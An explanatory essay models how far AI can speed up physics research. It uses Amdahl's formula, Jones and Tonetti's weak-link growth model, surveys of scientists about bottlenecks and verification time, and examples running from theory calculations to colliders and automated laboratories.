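If AI can speed up 40 days of a 100-day physics project, and work on the apparatus takes the other 60, an AI that works ten times faster cuts the project to 64 days. Making the AI a hundred times faster instead would speed up the project by only another 6%. Keeping the first AI and doing the apparatus work twice as fast would cut the project to 34 days.

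Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), a study of 207,000 research sessions with Claude, suggests 40% is a reasonable figure for research in general. AI could take over 27% to 52% of the hours researchers put into a new study, with a median of 38%, according to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (2026), a Chinese account of the work. If those hours disappeared, Amdahl's formula would give speed-ups of 1.4 to 2.1.

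Anthropic's economists also modeled research output. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), they estimated that output in statistics and computer science would about double with present AI and rise 15- or 16-fold if AI took over every step that isn't physical. In Amdahl's formula, a limit of 16 means physical steps make up about 6% of the work. The economists present these figures as scenarios that depend on their assumptions, not as forecasts. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry. Experimental physics is probably closer to chemistry than to statistics.

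### What the formula leaves out

Amdahl's formula treats the 60 days of building and measuring as fixed, but better ideas may reduce the number of experiments needed. If the project spends those 60 days on six equally long experiments and good advice makes three of them unnecessary, it takes 34 days instead of 64.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a search for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. Gary Peltz at Stanford University picked two candidates, and the company's Co-Scientist agent picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, two of the agent's drugs helped and neither of Peltz's did. Five drugs tested in one laboratory are weak evidence, and the account comes from the company that built the agent. Still, an agent that could do this regularly would save a lot of laboratory time.

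Three economists have built a model that allows for this effect. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, write the productivity of research as a product,

ω = αβγδ,

where the four factors stand for productivity in finding questions, having ideas, designing solutions and testing them. Doubling any one of the factors doubles the whole, so ideas that are ten times better lead to ten times as many discoveries from the same number of tests. In practice there is a limit here too. If one test in five now succeeds, choosing tests perfectly can produce at most five times as many successes.

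Steps can also overlap, since an agent can analyse Monday's data while Tuesday's measurement is running. Overlap alone can't bring the project below 60 days, but a second copy of the apparatus could, if physicists can divide the measurements between the two.

The formula can also be too optimistic, because it assumes that people who finish their thinking early can start using the apparatus right away. At a shared facility, the apparatus may already be running day and night with a queue of users. If each project needs 60 days on it, the facility completes one project every 60 days however quickly the users think. Google DeepMind points out that many scientists already struggle to get enough time at such facilities, and expects a large number of ideas from AI agents to make the shortage worse.

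### Weak links

Economists have a more general way of describing the same problem. In Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti treat an economy's output Y as the result of many tasks, all of them essential:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

Yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well more of one task can make up for less of another. The model assumes that σ is less than 1, with 0.3 as the main value, which makes the slowest tasks "weak links". If every task but one were done in unlimited amounts, output would equal the amount of the remaining task.

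With two tasks, thinking and measuring, and σ = 0.5, the formula becomes Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). If both tasks start at 2, output is 1. Ten times as much thinking raises output to 1.82, and with unlimited thinking it approaches only 2.

More generally, if AI becomes infinitely good at tasks that account for a share c of all costs, and the input to the other tasks stays the same, output rises by a factor of

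(1/(1 − c))^(σ/(1−σ)).

At σ = 0.5 this equals Amdahl's limit. The result depends strongly on σ:

| Elasticity σ | Automated tasks are 1/3 of costs | Automated tasks are 40% of costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.19 | 1.24 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| 0.75 | 3.38 | 4.63 |

The middle column shows Jones and Tonetti's example, in which AI does all cognitive work in the economy, which they estimate at a third of GDP. With σ = 0.3, infinite productivity in that third raises GDP by only 19% (they give 18%). The gain is smaller than in Amdahl's formula because nobody moves from the automated tasks to the remaining ones, which is similar to the situation at a fully booked facility.

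σ probably varies across physics. Where simulators are reliable, as for the layout of a superconducting chip, more computing can replace some measurements, so σ is fairly high. No amount of calculation can replace measuring the mass of a neutrino, so σ is close to zero there.

Jones and Tonetti base their forecasts on the history of American industry. In their model, machines or people can do each task, and firms switch to machines when machines become cheaper. The switch brings no immediate gain because the costs are equal at that moment. Productivity rises afterwards because machines improve faster than people, by at least 3 percentage points a year in their estimates. If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, American business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023.

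These estimates depend on knowing which tasks firms automated and when. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find this out, an approach they call their "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the estimated gap between machines and people in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

For the future, they let automation speed up the production of ideas as well as goods, so new ideas lead to more automation and more automation leads to new ideas. They consider two cases:

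- If AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be if growth stayed constant.
- If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 and incomes become infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks.

Jones and Tonetti describe these as two extremes and expect a mixture of the two. The figures come from a preliminary version dated 29 March 2026 and differ in other versions.

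The weak-link model fits physics only loosely. Its weak links are tasks that people still do, and *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of deciding what hypothesis to test. In an experiment, the weak link may be the rate at which a sample decays, which neither people nor robots can change. The model also treats ideas as a product of general spending, so it cannot represent a telescope that takes fifteen years to build. For both reasons, it probably understates the delays in physics.

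### What scientists say is holding them up

The best study on the subject is *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), released in September by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, a research group that studies the economics of technology. It is separate from the economists' paper of the same name. It combines 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini, a list of more than 2,600 specialised models, and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain.

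Most of the detailed figures below come from Hall's *Scientific American* article, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. The two figures on experiments as the main constraint come from *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), DeepTech深科技's Chinese account of the survey.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| My main bottleneck has moved downstream in the past two years | 44% |
| My backlog of untested hypotheses has grown | 41% |
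| Experiments and data collection are my main constraint (all fields) | 24% |
| The same, in physical sciences and engineering | 30% |
| I spend more than a tenth of the time AI saves me checking its output | 89% of those who save time |
| I spend more than a quarter of that time checking | 46% of those who save time |

"Downstream" means later in a project, towards experiments and data collection. The 30% is the closest figure for physics, but it combines physicists with chemists and engineers, and presumably theorists with experimentalists. Experiments were the most common answer across all fields, but seven in ten physical scientists and engineers named another constraint, so the survey doesn't show that experiments already hold back most of them.

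The scientists said AI saves them nearly 7 hours a week on average. In a 45-hour week, that makes the work about 1.2 times faster. According to DeepTech深科技, they put about a fifth of the saved time, or roughly an hour and a half, into experiments and data collection. Researchers in many fields already spent nearly eight hours a week on this work, so AI has given them perhaps 20% more time for it. Amdahl's formula, however, assumes they use all the saved time to finish the project.

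Checking AI's work reduces the time it saves. In the 100-day project, AI saved 36 days. If the physicists spend a quarter of those days checking its work, the project takes 73 days instead of 64, and the speed-up falls from 1.56 to 1.37. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, an interview with Mihai Codreanu, Gamble (2026) notes that checking a claim about the physical world usually means doing the experiment. A physicist can review an agent's code at a desk, but testing its prediction about a new material requires a sample.

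Hall points out that the team recruited the survey's scientists through online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented. The answers are all self-reported, including what scientists remember holding them up two years ago. A longer list of ideas is a problem only if it includes good ones that nobody has time to test. Codreanu told Gamble that the team didn't assess the quality of the untested hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth considering.

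Nearly half of the scientists also said that AI encourages safer, more incremental projects in their own work. DeepTech深科技 describes these as projects with plenty of data and clear ways to check the answer. If that continues, fields with little clean data could lose researchers to fields where AI already works well, which would widen the gap between them.

In OpenAI's study *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) report that 98% of surveyed scientists expect AI to speed up discovery in their field, most often because it completes research tasks faster. But all of them had signed up for a ChatGPT plan for academics, and completing tasks faster speeds up discovery only if the slow steps get faster too.

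### From theory to colliders

Theory can move fastest because many of its problems need no new data. In 2026 Matt von Hippel, a science writer who used to be a theoretical physicist, challenged AI companies to solve a problem from his old field, and Claude solved it about a month later. Von Hippel explains in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026) that he chose a calculation that researchers knew how to do in principle but that seemed to need too much computing. It concerns particle collisions in a simplified relative of the theory of the strong force, calculated to nine loops, the ninth level of successive corrections.

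Reading may become the slowest part of a theorist's work. Thang Luong, who led Google DeepMind's work on a mathematical agent, warns of "proof indigestion", in which AI produces results faster than people can review them. The problem could be worse in theoretical physics, which lacks the proof checkers that mathematicians have.

Physicists eventually need measurements to choose between competing theories of nature, as with quantum gravity. Agrawal and colleagues contrast "data-rich biology" with "anomaly-sparse physics". Anomalies are observations that existing theories can't explain, and physicists have few that bear on the basic laws.

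Table-top experiments vary more. Agents could make qubit calibration up to about twelve times faster, because people spend most of the calibration time on work between measurements.

In a precision experiment, taking readings uses most of the time, and halving the statistical error turns a 100-day run into a 400-day run. AI can shorten such a run mainly by helping to design a quieter instrument. If the random noise in each reading falls by 15%, the experiment reaches the same precision in 28% less time. Careful reasoning also matters when a systematic error is larger than the scatter, because somebody has to work out where the bias comes from.

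Construction takes up most of the time in collider and space mission projects. CERN's council approved the Large Hadron Collider in December 1994, and the machine produced its first collisions in November 2009. If a similar project took 20 years, including 4 years of design calculations, simulation and analysis, AI that did that work ten times faster would shorten the project to 16.4 years. Governments also decide when to fund such machines, and faster calculations would affect that decision only if they made the machine cheaper or the scientific case stronger.

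After a collider has run for ten years at a steady collision rate, halving its statistical error takes another thirty. Better analysis can replace some of those years by keeping more of the useful collisions. Agents could also make the largest difference in analysis, because it now takes people so long.

### Will experiments hold physics back for decades?

Some people expect experiments to limit progress for decades. This is nearly certain for questions that need a machine nobody has approved, unless construction changes. The weak-links model is a broader version of this argument. Agrawal and colleagues expect scientists' judgement to remain hard for AI to replace for about ten years, particularly where data are sparse.

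In 2025, McGreivy, whose own experience with neural networks in plasma physics was disappointing, expected AI to be a normal tool that brings uneven, incremental progress. He thought major breakthroughs in advanced AI could change this but were unlikely. Progress since then makes his forecast look too cautious for theory and computing, though it has held up much better for experiments.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement to economists treating bottlenecks as serious constraints. Economists are right that a bottleneck limits the whole process, since that follows from the arithmetic. It is much harder to know how long a particular bottleneck will last, and the evidence on that comes from past machines that could not reason about their own work.

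Optimists think automation will come much sooner. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, forecasts economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario Jones considered.

One argument for optimism is that AI can learn to do experiments by doing them. *Who's working on it*, an online survey of such efforts, argues that AI should run experiments with enough sensors to record how real projects fail and how people repair them. These records would capture some of the tacit knowledge that published results leave out. Some companies are now based on this idea.

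Public money is also going into automated laboratories. The US National Science Foundation has committed $100 million to a national network of them, according to Google DeepMind. It has also given Northwestern University $20 million for a laboratory that is meant to make and test more than 300,000 proteins in four years, DeepTech深科技 reports. If it meets that target, each protein will cost less than $70.

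That price is possible because every protein goes through the same steps in the same machines. Physics has some similar work, such as screening alloys or testing thin films, and robots could make it much cheaper within a few years. But many physics experiments use an apparatus that exists in only one laboratory, where a robot trained to handle standard sample plates is of little use. James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories are still mostly limited to some chemistry experiments. Google DeepMind, which is investing in such laboratories, says they suit only some fields and are expensive to build.

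Labs can also remove a limit by buying more apparatus. Ten identical set-ups collect data ten times as fast, which helps when random noise is the main source of error. However, a refrigerator for quantum chips costs several hundred thousand dollars, and ten copies of one design may share the same systematic errors.

Robots could eventually shorten construction too. Much of the time between approving a collider and running it goes on digging, manufacturing, assembly and waiting for money, and no law of physics fixes how long these take. Robots can do little to speed up experiments that have to wait for nature. Voyager 2 took 12 years to reach Neptune, and even a perfect detector has to wait for rare decays to happen. So the optimists are probably right about routine sample testing in the near term, and might be right about big machines later.

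### Finding more in old data

Physicists can also make discoveries without new apparatus, because earlier experiments recorded more than anyone had time to study. The agents' Lund plane measurement used collisions from a machine that CERN shut down in 2000. Agents suit this work, and researchers already use AI for data analysis more than for anything else. It accounts for about a third of research conversations with Claude and nearly half of those with Claude Code, its programming tool. Google DeepMind suggests that agents with secure access to restricted data could do analyses in days that now take years of doctoral work.

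Less is probably left to find in data that people have already searched thoroughly. Big surprises are unlikely in the central results of a famous collider experiment, because hundreds of physicists have worked on them. Records that nobody had a reason to combine, such as the muon tracks that would have exposed OPERA's faulty clock, are more promising.

An archive also has a fixed size, so there may be no fresh data to check whether a pattern an agent finds is more than noise. Physicists can search half the data and test the best idea on the other half, but each half gives a weaker signal. An effect five standard deviations above the noise in the full data would be about 3.5 above it in each half, and an effect at three would fall to about two, which the search could easily miss.

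Researchers also cannot use old data to study something the instrument wasn't sensitive to, or to find a fault that affected every reading. In 2007 the astronomer Duncan Lorimer and his colleagues reported the first known fast radio burst, a flash of radio waves lasting a few thousandths of a second, in data that the Parkes telescope in Australia had recorded in 2001. Some astronomers suspected it was interference from Earth until 2013, when a new survey with the same telescope found four more.
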